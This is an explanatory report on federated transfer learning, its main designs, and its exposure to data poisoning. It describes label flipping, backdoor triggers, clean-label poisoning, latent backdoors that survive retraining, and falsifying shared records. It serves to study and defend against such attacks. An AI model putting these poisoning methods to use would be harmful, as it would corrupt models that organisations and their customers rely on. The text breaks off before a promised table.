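# Federated transfer learning and its security against data poisoning

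## What federated transfer learning and data poisoning are

Federated transfer learning lets several organisations train machine learning models together when they cannot pool their data and their data have little in common. It combines two older techniques, federated learning and transfer learning. In federated learning, several data holders train a model by exchanging model updates or intermediate results without sharing their raw data. Transfer learning applies what a model has learned from one dataset to another. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone corrupts the training records or their labels so that the trained model works incorrectly. It is a concern in federated transfer learning because federated learning leaves no one able to inspect all the training data, and transfer learning makes one party's model depend on data that someone else collected.

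### Federated learning and its three cases

The name federated learning comes from a group at Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train models on the photos and typed text that people keep on their phones, without uploading any of it. Their algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. A server holds the current model, which is a long list of numerical parameters. It picks a random fraction of the clients (the devices or organisations that hold data) and sends each of them a copy. Each chosen client splits its records into small batches and adjusts the parameters batch by batch, in the direction that lowers the model's error, going through its records once or several times. It then returns the adjusted parameters, and the server averages what comes back:

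$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the model that client $k$ returned, $n_k$ is the number of records that client holds, and $n$ is the total number of records held by the clients in the average. If three clients hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, their models get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins.

The server receives model parameters but not the training records, so it cannot check whether a client trained on true data. A client with more records also has more influence on the average. McMahan and colleagues knew that a deployed system would have clients that send corrupted updates, but they left that problem outside the scope of their work.

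Averaging makes sense only if every client trains the same model, which requires inputs in the same format. Organisations often hold data in different formats. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) therefore sorts the possible collaborations by what the parties have in common. Each party's data can be thought of as a table with one row per individual, one column per feature, and perhaps a column for the label, which is what the model is to predict.

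Two banks in different regions record the same things about different customers, so their tables have the same columns but different rows. Training a model across them is horizontal federated learning. A bank and a retailer in the same city share most of their customers, but the bank records income and credit history while the retailer records browsing and purchases. Their tables therefore have mostly the same rows but different columns, and training across them is vertical federated learning. If the retailer is in a different city, the two tables share few rows and few columns. Federated transfer learning is meant for this case, which Yang and colleagues illustrate with a bank in China and an e-commerce company in the United States. Their conditions for two parties $i$ and $j$ are as follows.

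| Case | Features | Labels | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | $X_i = X_j$ | $Y_i = Y_j$ | $I_i \neq I_j$ |
| Vertical | $X_i \neq X_j$ | $Y_i \neq Y_j$ | $I_i = I_j$ |
| Transfer | $X_i \neq X_j$ | $Y_i \neq Y_j$ | $I_i \neq I_j$ |

The parties in the last line still share a few individuals, who appear in both tables. Yang and colleagues use these overlapping records to learn a common description of the two parties' customers, and then apply it to everyone else.

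The classification is still in use. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) repeats it but drops the overlap condition from the transfer case. Its version covers any use of knowledge from one domain to improve performance in another. Much of the literature has also moved toward this broader definition, and the change matters when determining which attacks work on which systems.

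### Transfer learning, and two settings with one name

*A Comprehensive Survey of Federated Transfer Learning* (Guo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) defines a domain as a set of features together with a probability distribution over their values. A task is a set of possible labels together with the function that assigns them. Transfer learning uses what is known about a source domain and its task to improve predictions in a target domain. Suppose the retailer wants to offer its customers credit but has never lent money, so it has no record of who repays. The bank has years of such records, so its data form the source domain and the retailer's data form the target domain.

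Any difference between the two distributions is a domain shift. The retailer's customers may be younger than the bank's, which Guo and colleagues class as covariate shift. Defaults may be more common in the retailer's city (prior shift), or the same income and debts may imply a different risk there because rents are higher (label concept shift). In each case, a model that is accurate in the first city can make errors in the second even if nobody has poisoned the data. Domain shift also makes attackers harder to identify, since an honest party with unusual customers will send unusual updates.

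In a neural network, the earlier layers form a feature extractor, which turns raw input into a vector of numbers called the representation. The last layers, the classification layers, turn the representation into a predicted class. Transfer learning usually treats these two parts differently. The usual reason, given in *FedHealth* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), is that lower layers learn general, low-level features that are useful across tasks, while higher layers are specific to one task. One can therefore freeze the extractor, meaning that training no longer changes its parameters, and retrain only the layers above it.

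Federated transfer learning refers to two different settings. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2018) introduced the first, which this report calls the two-party setting, in *A Secure Federated Transfer Learning Framework*. It matches the case of the bank and the retailer. Party A holds features and labels, party B holds different features and no labels, and a limited number of individuals appear in both tables. Each party has its own network, and training makes the two networks' representations of the same person more similar.

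The second setting comes from FedHealth. Its data came from 30 volunteers who each wore the same model of smartphone at the waist while walking, sitting or lying down. Chen and colleagues trained an initial model on the server with data from 25 volunteers and treated the other five as isolated users who would adapt it. Every user supplied the same types of accelerometer and gyroscope readings. By the conditions in the table above, this is horizontal learning with a step of personal adjustment, yet Chen and colleagues classify it as federated transfer learning in Yang and colleagues' sense. *Let's Focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) applies the design to images. A server trains an extractor on public data, and many clients then train only the classification layers on their private data. The paper also describes participants in federated transfer learning as holding different features,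 although all its clients feed images into one shared network. This report calls this arrangement the frozen-extractor setting.

Other authors use the term more broadly. Guo and colleagues apply it to any federated learning that uses transfer techniques to handle differences in data or devices, data that keep arriving, or a shortage of labels. They move Yang and colleagues' category into vertical federated learning because so few people have studied it. *FedFusion* (2025) addresses mismatched feature sets and scarce labels under domain shift in a single framework.

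The distinction between the two settings matters because there are good reasons to think that security results often will not carry over from one to the other. An attack that succeeds in one may be impossible or pointless in the other. In the frozen-extractor setting, many clients send updates to the same layers, so a server can compare the updates and limit the influence of outliers, using defences known as robust aggregation. Two parties with different networks do not provide a group of comparable updates. The attacker's abilities also differ. A client in the frozen-extractor setting has its own labels and knows the public data and the pretrained model, but it cannot change the extractor. Party B in the two-party setting has no labels to falsify, but its data shape its own extractor from the start.

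### Kinds of poisoning

The US standards institute NIST distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or alters records. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters directly, which in federated learning means sending a falsified update that isn't computed from any data. Model poisoning is at least as powerful in federated averaging, because a client can directly write any update that false records would produce. Data poisoning is easier to carry out, since a participant can change labels on its own device without knowing the model or tampering with the training software, as Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) note in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*.

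Attacks also differ in aim. An availability attack lowers the model's accuracy across all classes until the model is useless. NIST regards such attacks as usually detectable because overall performance collapses. An attack on chosen classes is harder to notice, as Tolpegin and colleagues showed in the classic demonstration. They worked in the horizontal setting, dividing CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, among 50 participants. The malicious participants relabelled all their dogs as cats, a technique called label flipping. When 40% of the participants were malicious, the final model recognised none of the dogs in the test set, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Losing one of ten equally common classes can lower overall accuracy by at most ten percentage points, so an operator who watches only that figure could mistake the damage for a mediocre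 training run. However, 40% is a large share of malicious participants. When 10% were malicious, the model's accuracy on dogs fell by about eight points.

Tolpegin and colleagues use "targeted" for attacks on whole classes, whereas NIST reserves the term for attacks on a few particular inputs.

A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. In the first published version, from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a class they had chosen, so the model learned to associate the patch with that class. Arazzi and colleagues give the example of a car's vision system that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the trigger is present. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) treats backdoors as a form of targeted poisoning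 in which the model still performs well at its main task, so accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor test for them. Experimenters instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. The attacker must be able to plant the association during training and later present the trigger to the finished model.

Some attackers control the inputs but not the labels. NIST calls their method clean-label poisoning, and notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned records than backdoors that also change labels. In the two-party setting, party B is this kind of attacker, because the retailer can falsify its customer records but the bank supplies the labels showing who repaid.

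### Who the attacker is, and where false data can enter

Much of the security work on federated learning addresses honest-but-curious parties rather than poisoners. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn other parties' data from the messages it receives. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol or feed it false data. Liu and colleagues assume that both parties are honest-but-curious and state that their protocol does not deal with malicious ones. Yang and colleagues do consider a party that fakes its input in vertical learning to extract one of its partner's intermediate values. They argue that the fake input would distort the next round of training and alarm the partner, who would then stop. That may be true of a crude fake, but a poisoner has a strong incentive to keep the visible training error low, and their argument does not apply to one who succeeds.

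The malicious party does not have to be a client. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2022), in *Federated and Transfer Learning*, attribute data poisoning to malicious clients, but backdoors to both malicious clients and malicious servers. In the frozen-extractor setting, the server chooses the public data and trains the extractor, but it may not have made either from scratch. According to NIST, an attacker with modest funds could gain control of a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. Clients in this setting retrain the last few layers of the model, and NIST describes latent backdoors that researchers designed to survive such retraining, even on clean data.

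An attacker can also target the overlapping records, which are a much smaller set. Suppose the bank has 100,000 customers and shares 200 of them with the retailer. Twenty false records among those 200 would make up only 0.02% of the bank's data but 10% of the data linking the two firms. The resulting errors can spread to every retail customer who isn't also a customer of the bank.

Attackers have another way to poison training in designs where the parties exchange predictions. Each party runs its own model on a common set of public inputs and shares the results, and the others train their models to reproduce them. This method, called distillation, lets the parties use different networks. A party can mislead the others through its predictions alone, and whoever assembles the public inputs controls which examples those predictions cover.

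| Where false data can enter | Who controls it | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Public or source data, and the pretrained model | The publisher of the data or model, and the server that adopts them; in the two-party setting, the party with the source domain | Every client that builds on the extractor; in the two-party setting, the party with the target domain |
| A party's private records and labels | That party, or an intruder in its systems | Everyone who uses the jointly trained model |
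| The overlapping records | Each party for its own features, and the party with labels for the labels | Mainly the party with the target domain, including on customers outside the overlap |
| The public inputs on which parties exchange predictions | Whoever assembled the inputs, and each party for its own predictions | Every party that trains on the others' predictions |

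## How parties with little overlap share knowledge

Organisations whose data have little in common can still train together if something links their models. The two-party protocol of Liu and colleagues uses individuals who appear in both parties' tables. FedHealth uses a pretrained network that every user downloads. FedMD, designed for parties whose models have different architectures, uses a set of public inputs on which every party makes predictions. The type of link determines which organisations can work together and how one party's bad data can reach another.

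| Design | What the parties must have in common | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party protocol | Some individuals in both tables, and labels for some of them | Encrypted representations, and encrypted quantities computed from the labels |
| FedHealth | The same type of input and the same network architecture | Model parameters |
| FedMD | Public data that every party's model accepts as input, and the same list of classes | Predictions on the public data |

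### Matching two parties through the customers they share

Suppose again that a bank wants to help a retailer predict who will repay a loan. The bank, party A, has a label for each of its customers, +1 if they repaid and −1 if they defaulted. The retailer, party B, has no labels. The two firms first compare encrypted customer IDs to find the people who appear in both tables. Each firm then runs its records through its own neural network. The networks take different inputs and may have different layers, but both must output vectors of the same length. These vectors are the firms' representations of their customers. For customer $i$, the bank's representation is $u_i^A$ and the retailer's is $u_i^B$.

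The bank condenses all its labelled customers into a single vector, and the dot product of that vector with a retail customer's representation is the customer's score:

$$\Phi_A = \frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i=1}^{N_A} y_i\,u_i^A, \qquad \varphi(u^B) = \Phi_A \cdot u^B$$

Here $N_A$ is the number of the bank's customers and $y_i$ is the label of customer $i$. Liu and colleagues call $\varphi$ the translator function. A positive score predicts repayment and a negative score predicts default.

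In an invented example, the bank has four customers and each representation has two entries. The customers who repaid have representations (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4), and those who defaulted have (−0.6, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2). Multiplying each vector by its label reverses the signs of the last two, so the sum is (3.4, 0.4), and dividing by four gives a $\Phi_A$ of (0.85, 0.10). One of the retailer's customers, who is unknown to the bank, has the representation (0.5, −0.3). The score is 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.10 × (−0.3) = 0.395, which predicts repayment.

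When the two classes are equally common, $\Phi_A$ is half the difference between their averages. The average here is (0.9, 0.2) for those who repaid and (−0.8, 0) for those who defaulted. The score therefore measures how far a customer's vector points in the direction that separates good borrowers from bad ones at the bank. That is useful only if the same direction has the same meaning in the retailer's network, and two networks trained separately would give no reason to expect this. Training has to bring it about, by minimising

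$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N_c}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\varphi(u_i^B)}\right) + \gamma\sum_{i=1}^{N_{AB}}\left\|u_i^A-u_i^B\right\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|\theta^A\|^2+\|\theta^B\|^2\right)$$

The first sum is the label loss over the $N_c$ retail customers for whom the bank has labels. It is large when the translator gives these customers the wrong scores. A score of 0.395 gives a loss of 0.515 if the customer repaid and 0.910 if the customer defaulted.

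The second sum is the alignment loss, which covers all $N_{AB}$ shared customers, labeled or not. If the bank represents someone as (0.8, 0.4) and the retailer represents the same person as (0.2, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.40, and training pulls the two vectors together. The setting $\gamma$ controls the weight of the alignment loss relative to the label loss. Liu and colleagues also allow the negative dot product of the two vectors as the alignment loss, and they used it in their credit experiments. The last term discourages large values in the networks' parameters, $\theta^A$ and $\theta^B$.

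Neither party can minimise this alone. To improve its network, the retailer needs $\Phi_A$, the labels and the bank's representations of the shared customers, and the bank needs the retailer's representations. Each party sends what the other needs, encrypted so that the recipient can calculate with the numbers but not read them. The recipient calculates the encrypted changes to its own parameters, adds random numbers to hide them, and sends the result back for decryption. It then subtracts the random numbers from the decrypted result and updates its network.

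The encryption does not handle logarithms, so Liu and colleagues replace the label loss for each customer with the approximation $\log 2 - y\varphi/2 + \varphi^2/8$. For the customer who scored 0.395, this agrees with the exact loss to three decimal places. It is much less accurate for large scores. For a customer who repaid and scored 4, the exact loss is about 0.02, but the approximation gives 0.69, the same as for a score of zero. In the experiments, the approximate and exact versions still reached similar accuracy. The protocol also requires a lot of communication. With 64 numbers in each representation, the parties send about 1 MB per record in each direction.

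The retailer cannot make predictions alone, even after training, because it holds only the network that turns a new customer's record into a representation, while the bank holds $\Phi_A$. The retailer encrypts the representation and sends it to the bank, which multiplies it by $\Phi_A$, adds a random number and returns the result. The retailer decrypts the sum and sends it back. The bank then subtracts its random number to get the score and tells the retailer the predicted label.

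Liu and colleagues tested the protocol on NUS-WIDE, a collection of Flickr images. Party A held the images' text tags and labels, while party B held visual features such as colour histograms. The task was to tell whether an image belonged to one category, such as "person", with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. They compared transfer with three kinds of model trained without a partner. Logistic regression did best of the three every time. They measured performance by the weighted F1 score, which combines the share of each class's predicted members that are correct with the share of its true members that the model finds. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing between two equally common classes scores about 0.5.

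| Category | Labelled training records | Transfer | Logistic regression alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 100 | 0.692 ± 0.062 | 0.685 ± 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Water | 200 | 0.702 ± 0.010 | 0.672 ± 0.023 | 0.030 |
| Person | 100 | 0.697 ± 0.010 | 0.694 ± 0.026 | 0.003 |
| Person | 200 | 0.733 ± 0.009 | 0.720 ± 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Sky | 100 | 0.700 ± 0.022 | 0.694 ± 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Sky | 200 | 0.718 ± 0.033 | 0.696 ± 0.026 | 0.022 |

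Transfer scored higher in every row, but only slightly. Each figure comes from three runs on different random divisions of the data, and only two of the six differences (water and person, each with 200 labels) are larger than the variation between runs in both methods. Transfer also helped more with 200 labels than with 100 in all three categories, the opposite of what one would expect if its main benefit were to make up for scarce labels. A later variant of the protocol, which replaces the encryption with secret sharing, scored 0.703 and 0.735 on "person", which does little to change these findings.

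The more serious limitation is that the number of shared images was half the number of images in the category, while federated transfer learning is meant for parties with little overlap. The credit-default test used 30,000 customer records. Party A had payment histories, bill balances and labels, and party B had age, sex, education and marital status. This split is closer to a real partnership, but Liu and colleagues used it mainly to test running time and a method for choosing training settings. The test of training settings still had 6,000 shared customers, with labels for only 200 training records. Liu and colleagues also found that performance improved as the number of shared records grew, so their main results probably overstate how well the method would work for two firms that share 200 customers out of 100,000.

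### How much overlap there is, and what to do without it

Very few databases match each other well. In *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined a public corpus of 100,000 databases built from Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia. They drew 1,000 databases at random, treated each as a separate party, compared all the pairs, and repeated this ten times. They counted a pair as potential partners if a chain of shared columns connected the two databases. Among those pairs, 0.2% had records that matched in full and 3.5% had records that matched in part. Another 70.9% shared features but had no matching records, and the remaining 25.4% shared neither.

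These figures do not estimate how often two companies share customers. The tables in the corpus average 118 rows and cover subjects from clinical trials to sport, and the count requires records to match exactly. Firms that consider working together have often chosen each other because they know their customers overlap. Still, most research on vertical federated learning assumes the full match that Wu and colleagues found in 0.2% of pairs, and that assumption looks hard to defend as a default.

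When some records match, the usual approach is to fill in what the others are missing. FedCVT, a method that Wu and colleagues describe, estimates the representation the absent party would have produced and gives unlabelled records provisional labels. Training then relies on guesses that may be wrong. To reduce this risk, *Reliable Imputed-Sample Assisted Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) estimates how uncertain each filled-in record is and keeps only those with low uncertainty. It reports a 48% gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1% of records overlapping.

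That impressive figure comes from an easy test, CIFAR-10. Splitting photographs vertically means giving the parties different parts or features of the same picture, and these predict one another far better than a shopping history predicts income. The same caution applies to *Mixture of Predefined Experts* (2026), which tested a design for unmatched records on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The design matched established methods when every record was aligned and beat them by up to five percentage points as more data went missing. *UniTrans* (2025) addresses a more realistic case, in which hospitals learn from patients they share and apply the knowledge to patients seen at only one of them. Earlier work on domain shift in vertical federated learning had looked only at the shared patients.

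If the parties share features but have no exact matches, they can link records that are similar. This suits data about houses or products, where locations or descriptions are close but not identical. The simplest version pairs each record with its nearest counterpart and trains as usual, which ignores information from other close candidates. FedSim, another method in the survey by Wu and colleagues, uses several near neighbours and gives the model a measure of how similar each one is. These methods have so far worked mainly on simple numerical features such as coordinates.

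Other designs rely on the features that the parties share instead of linking individuals. *FedCARE* (2026) divides each hospital's features into those that every hospital records and those that only it records. *FedFusion* gives clients encoders suited to their own features and averages their classifiers using weights based on similarity. Both require a common task, and FedCARE also needs some common features for the shared part to carry any information.

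Wu and colleagues found no working vertical method for the last quarter of the pairs, which have neither shared features nor matching records. In their example, a bank and a bitcoin company want to detect money laundering together. Bitcoin wallets are anonymous, so the two firms cannot tell which wallet belongs to which account holder. The two-party protocol cannot help them because its alignment loss would have no matching records to compare.

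### Starting everyone from the same model

FedHealth requires its users to have the same kind of sensor data, but not data about the same individuals, so it avoids the problem of overlap. The server first trains a network on its available data and sends the network to every user. Each user trains a copy on their own labelled recordings and uploads the encrypted parameters. The server uses these parameters to update the network and sends out the new version, which each user then adapts.

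In the last step, Chen and colleagues freeze the convolutional layers, which pick out short patterns in the motion signals, along with the pooling layers that condense their output. Only the fully connected layers near the end continue to change. The user minimises the ordinary classification error plus $\eta$ times an alignment loss called CORAL, short for correlation alignment:

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S - C_T\|_F^2$$

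Here $d$ is the length of the representation, and $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of the source and the target. A covariance matrix records how much each entry of the representation varies and how strongly each pair of entries varies together. The double bars with the subscript $F$ mean that we square every entry of the difference and add up the results. Suppose the representation has two entries. In the source, each has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5. In the target, the variances are 1 and 2 and the covariance is 0. The squared differences add up to 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5, and dividing by $4 \times 2^2 = 16$ gives a loss of about 0.094.

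CORAL comes from research in which one person holds data from both domains. *Deep CORAL* (2016) developed this form of the loss for neural networks whose target data have no labels, and *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives the standard version, which computes both covariance matrices from data. A FedHealth user cannot calculate that version because the source recordings stay on the server. Chen and colleagues therefore compute the covariances from the weights of the server's and the user's networks. This substitute is indirect, because two networks with similar weights can still produce very different representations when one person's movements differ from another's.

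*Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that even the standard version of CORAL may miss more complex structure, because it matches only second-order statistics (variances and covariances). If walking had positive values and sitting negative ones in the source domain, and exactly the reverse were true in the target, the covariances would be identical and alignment would miss the reversal. Labels in the target domain, which FedHealth's users have, prevent this mistake, but alignment alone does not.

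Chen and colleagues treated five volunteers as isolated users. On their data, the server's unadapted model averaged 94.1% accuracy, and FedHealth averaged 99.4%. Accuracy rose for every volunteer, by between 3.9 and 7.4 percentage points. For one of them, the share of walking correctly recognised rose from 70.4% to 88.9%. Those percentages could have come from a test with as few as 27 samples of walking, in which case FedHealth recognised only five more samples correctly.

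The source of the gain is less clear. Chen and colleagues also tried retraining the upper layers without any alignment loss, and with a different alignment loss in place of CORAL. They report that these kinds of transfer beat no transfer by about four points on average. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training the model on the user's own recordings, with CORAL adding at most a little. A support vector machine, a much simpler type of model, also averaged 94.1%. Because the unadapted baseline never trained on the user's recordings, the comparison does not show how much the users gained from one another's uploads.

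### Exchanging predictions between different models

FedHealth's users all run the same network. Companies often will not accept this, because they have already built a model for their own needs or do not want to reveal its design. *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019) lets each party keep its own architecture and exchange predictions instead of parameters. Each party has a small private dataset with labels and access to a large public dataset.

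1. Each party trains its model on the public data and then on its private data. This happens once.
2. Every party runs its model on the same selection of public inputs and sends the class scores to a server.
3. The server averages the scores for each input and returns the average, called the consensus.
4. Each party trains its model to reproduce the consensus on those inputs.
5. Each party trains briefly on its private data again, and the parties return to step 2.

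The consensus for a public input $x$ is $\tilde f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_k f_k(x)$, where $f_k(x)$ is the list of scores from party $k$ and $m$ is the number of parties. If three models give an image scores of 2.0, 1.4 and −0.4 for the class "bear", the consensus score is 1.0, and all three models move toward it. The party that gave −0.4 learns from the others that the image has some bear-like features, without seeing their data or models.

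The public inputs don't have to come from the classes the parties care about. In one experiment, the parties wanted to recognise handwritten letters but exchanged predictions on pictures of digits. In another, they wanted to recognise classes from CIFAR-100 but exchanged predictions on images from CIFAR-10. Ten parties, each with a different convolutional network, exchanged scores on 5,000 public inputs per round. In some tests, each party had only three private examples of each class.

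In the hardest test, each party had examples of only one kind of animal or object from each broad group but was tested on the entire group. A party that had seen only wolves, for example, had to recognise lions as large carnivores, which it could hardly have learned from its private data. Across the experiments, Li and Wang report an average accuracy gain of 20% over training on only the public data and a party's own data. The models' accuracy was usually only a few percent below what pooling everyone's private data would have achieved. In the hardest test, pooling gave an accuracy of between 48% and 59%, so models that came close to it still made many errors.

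The need for public data limits where FedMD can be used. *Personalized Federated Learning for Intelligent IoT Applications* (2020) explains that a model can learn from another's outputs only if both have processed the same input. The bank and the retailer could not use FedMD directly, because no single record would fit both the bank's model of income and debts and the retailer's model of purchases. But where suitable data exist, the method needs no shared individuals, and the amount of communication does not grow with the size of the models.

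### Large pretrained models and small local ones

More recent work applies the same ideas to foundation models, large models pretrained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. A hospital or a phone often cannot run such a model, so the server keeps it and the clients run small models. *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) describes transfer in both directions. The server's model can help train a client's small model, alongside the client's private data. The clients' models can also improve the server's model by transferring knowledge through public data.

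Sending knowledge up to the server is harder than sending it down, because clients cannot retrain the large model themselves. *FedGRPO* (2026) describes two common solutions. Clients can train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to the large model, and upload only that, or they can generate synthetic records that resemble their private data and upload those. Both require frequent, large uploads. FedGRPO instead trains the large model on rewards that the clients supply.

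*EFFEKT* (2026) trains vision models in repeated rounds. In each round, the server distils what the clients' small models have learned into the foundation model, using a compact update that leaves most of its parameters unchanged. The server then realigns the large and small models. The method needs the foundation model's internal representations and raw class scores. Commercial models available only through an online interface may provide neither, so companies that rent them may be unable to use the method.

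*ECLIPSE* (2026) argues that skipping the upward step and compressing a foundation model into a smaller one for every client can work poorly when clients' data differ, because the compressed model has not learned what the clients know about the task. It also criticises the common reliance on public datasets and on uploading local models, which increases communication and may create security risks. Its own design centres on exchanging embeddings (representations).

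### When transfer hurts

A party can end up worse off than if it had trained alone, even when everyone is honest. This is negative transfer. *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks* (2026) measures it for client $k$ as

$$\Delta_k = \text{acc}_k^{\text{local-only}} - \text{acc}_k^{\text{federated}}$$

with the same computing budget for both. A hospital whose model is 82% accurate on its own and 79% accurate after joining has a $\Delta_k$ of three percentage points. *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) also subtracts the federated result from the local one, but it measures expected error on the target data instead of accuracy, so there a positive number means that transfer helped. Studies that report only how the federated model compares with other federated models leave this question unanswered.

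An average over clients can hide serious harm. If nine clients gain three points each and the tenth loses twelve, the average gain is still 1.5 points. *FedeKD* (2026), which studies distillation between clients with different data, therefore reports results for the worst-off client and the lower end of the range as well as the mean. In its classification tests, its method limited the worst client's loss better than the alternatives on every dataset and at every level of difference between the clients' data.

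Each of the three designs can fail differently. The two-party protocol can fail if the shared customers are unlike the others. People with accounts at both the lender and the retailer may be richer than the retailer's other customers, or pay their debts for different reasons. Training could then align the two representations of every shared customer almost perfectly and still give everyone else the wrong scores. The alignment loss would not reveal this, because it is computed only on the shared customers.

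The frozen layers are the likely source of trouble in FedHealth. If they do not capture some feature of how a person with a walking frame moves, retraining the layers above cannot recover it. Unfreezing the frozen layers would help, but a user may have too few recordings to retrain them well.

FedMD depends on the quality of the other parties' predictions. Li and Wang found that much weaker models lowered the whole group's accuracy when they had equal weight in the consensus, and that reducing their weight helped. But weak models are not always easy to identify. In one set of experiments, Li and Wang slightly reduced the weight of a model with a very simple architecture, yet in the hardest test that model outperformed the version of itself trained on everyone's pooled data.

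The obvious safeguard is to train a second model without transfer and discard the transferred model if it does worse. An early version of the protocol from Liu and colleagues includes this check. It requires labelled data from the target domain, but transfer is usually used because such data are scarce. The retailer has no labels, and the bank can supply them only for customers it knows. The firms would have to judge the model on the shared customers, although the people most likely to receive wrong scores are those the bank has never seen. The firms also cannot determine from the check why a model did worse, because an honest partner with unsuitable data and a partner who falsified its records can cause the same loss of accuracy.

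## What proofs and bounds guarantee

The strongest proofs about federated transfer learning concern privacy. Liu and colleagues prove that neither firm in their two-party protocol can work out the other's data from the messages it receives. Their proofs do not address whether those data are true. Theorems about domain shift and robust aggregation are more relevant to poisoning, but researchers derived them for other settings, and they apply to federated transfer learning only where their assumptions hold.

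### Hiding the numbers

Liu and colleagues give two versions of their protocol. One uses additively homomorphic encryption, which lets someone add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by a known one, without being able to read the encrypted numbers. These operations are enough for the bank to score a customer from an encrypted representation. The bank then adds a random number to hide the score from the retailer, which holds the key. If the score is 0.395 and the random number is 7.2, the retailer decrypts 7.595 and learns nothing about the score. The firms protect the gradients in the same way during training. A gradient is the list of changes to a network's parameters that would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

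The other version uses secret sharing. The firms split each private value into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, and each firm holds one of them. To add two shared values, each firm adds its own shares. Multiplication takes more work, because the product contains terms that mix one firm's shares with the other's. The firms therefore prepare three numbers in advance, $d$, $e$ and $f = de$, which they also hold only as shares. To multiply $x$ by $y$, they reveal the differences $s = x - d$ and $t = y - e$. Since $d$ and $e$ are random and neither firm knows them, the differences disclose nothing about $x$ and $y$. The product is

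$$xy = f + s\,e + t\,d + s\,t$$

and each firm can calculate its share of the right-hand side by itself. If $x = 5$, $y = 3$, $d = 2$ and $e = 4$, then $f = 8$, $s = 3$ and $t = -1$, and the sum is 8 + 12 − 2 − 3 = 15.

Liu and colleagues prove that the encrypted version is secure as long as its encryption is. They also prove that the secret-sharing version is secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power, provided that the adversary corrupts at most one participant and only observes. The limit of one participant matters because the firms rely on a third party to help them prepare the random numbers. If the third party colluded with the bank, the two could reconstruct the retailer's random numbers and use them to recover the values they protected.

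The first theorem also uses "secure" in a fairly weak sense. It requires only that infinitely many inputs from the retailer would have given the bank the same output. The protocol would still count as secure if the bank could work out that a customer had spent between £500 and £501, because infinitely many amounts lie in that range. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is more flexible than one that allows no leakage.

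Both theorems assume honest-but-curious parties. Liu and colleagues briefly consider a bank that fakes its input by setting every entry but one to zero. The bank might then learn one entry of the retailer's representation, but not the customer's record or the retailer's network. They add that neither firm would get correct predictions. That may deter a bank that wants to spy on its partner, but not one that wants to poison the model, since its goal is to cause wrong predictions.

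### Correct arithmetic on false records

A protocol can also protect the calculation against a party that cheats. *Secure and Efficient Federated Transfer Learning* (Sharma, Xing and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the two-party design on SPDZ, a family of secret-sharing protocols for malicious parties. In SPDZ, every shared value $x$ has a tag $\alpha x$, where $\alpha$ is a secret key that no party knows in full. If the retailer adds 1 to its share of a value during the calculation, it would have to add $\alpha$ to its share of the tag to keep the two consistent, but it can only guess $\alpha$. Before accepting a result, the parties check a random combination of the values they have revealed against the tags and abandon the calculation if the check fails.

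With the checks, one round of training on 500 records took 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for a version for honest-but-curious parties and about 35 seconds for homomorphic encryption. The 1.4 and 0.8 second figures exclude the time needed to prepare random numbers. Sharma and colleagues also simulated both parties on a single computer, so two firms in different cities should expect longer times.

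Sharma and colleagues prove that this version is secure against a malicious party, but they assume that the party computes honestly on its own data and cheats only in the joint calculation. They defend this assumption by correctly pointing out that no protocol of this kind protects against false inputs. The assumption excludes data poisoning from the theorem. A bank that records a defaulter as having repaid can create valid shares of the false label and valid tags for every later step, so the check passes because the arithmetic is correct.

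*VerifyTL* (2020), another design for collaborative transfer learning, also uses SPDZ and describes the tags as verifying that all inputs and outputs are correct. "Correct" here can only mean that nobody has tampered with a value since its owner entered it.

Stronger privacy can make poisoning harder to notice. Yang and colleagues argued that a faked input would disturb training and alarm the other party. In the secret-sharing protocol of Liu and colleagues, both firms see the training loss after every round. Sharma and colleagues hide the loss to prevent leaks and after each round reveal only whether it has stopped improving, which leaves each firm much less information for detecting a disturbance.

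The translator example shows how much false labels can distort the scores even when the calculation is correct. Of the bank's four customers, the two who repaid have representations (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4), and the two who defaulted have (−0.6, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2). Suppose someone at the bank flips some of the labels but leaves the representations unchanged. The table gives the resulting scores for the retail customer at (0.5, −0.3) and for another at (0.1, 0.7).

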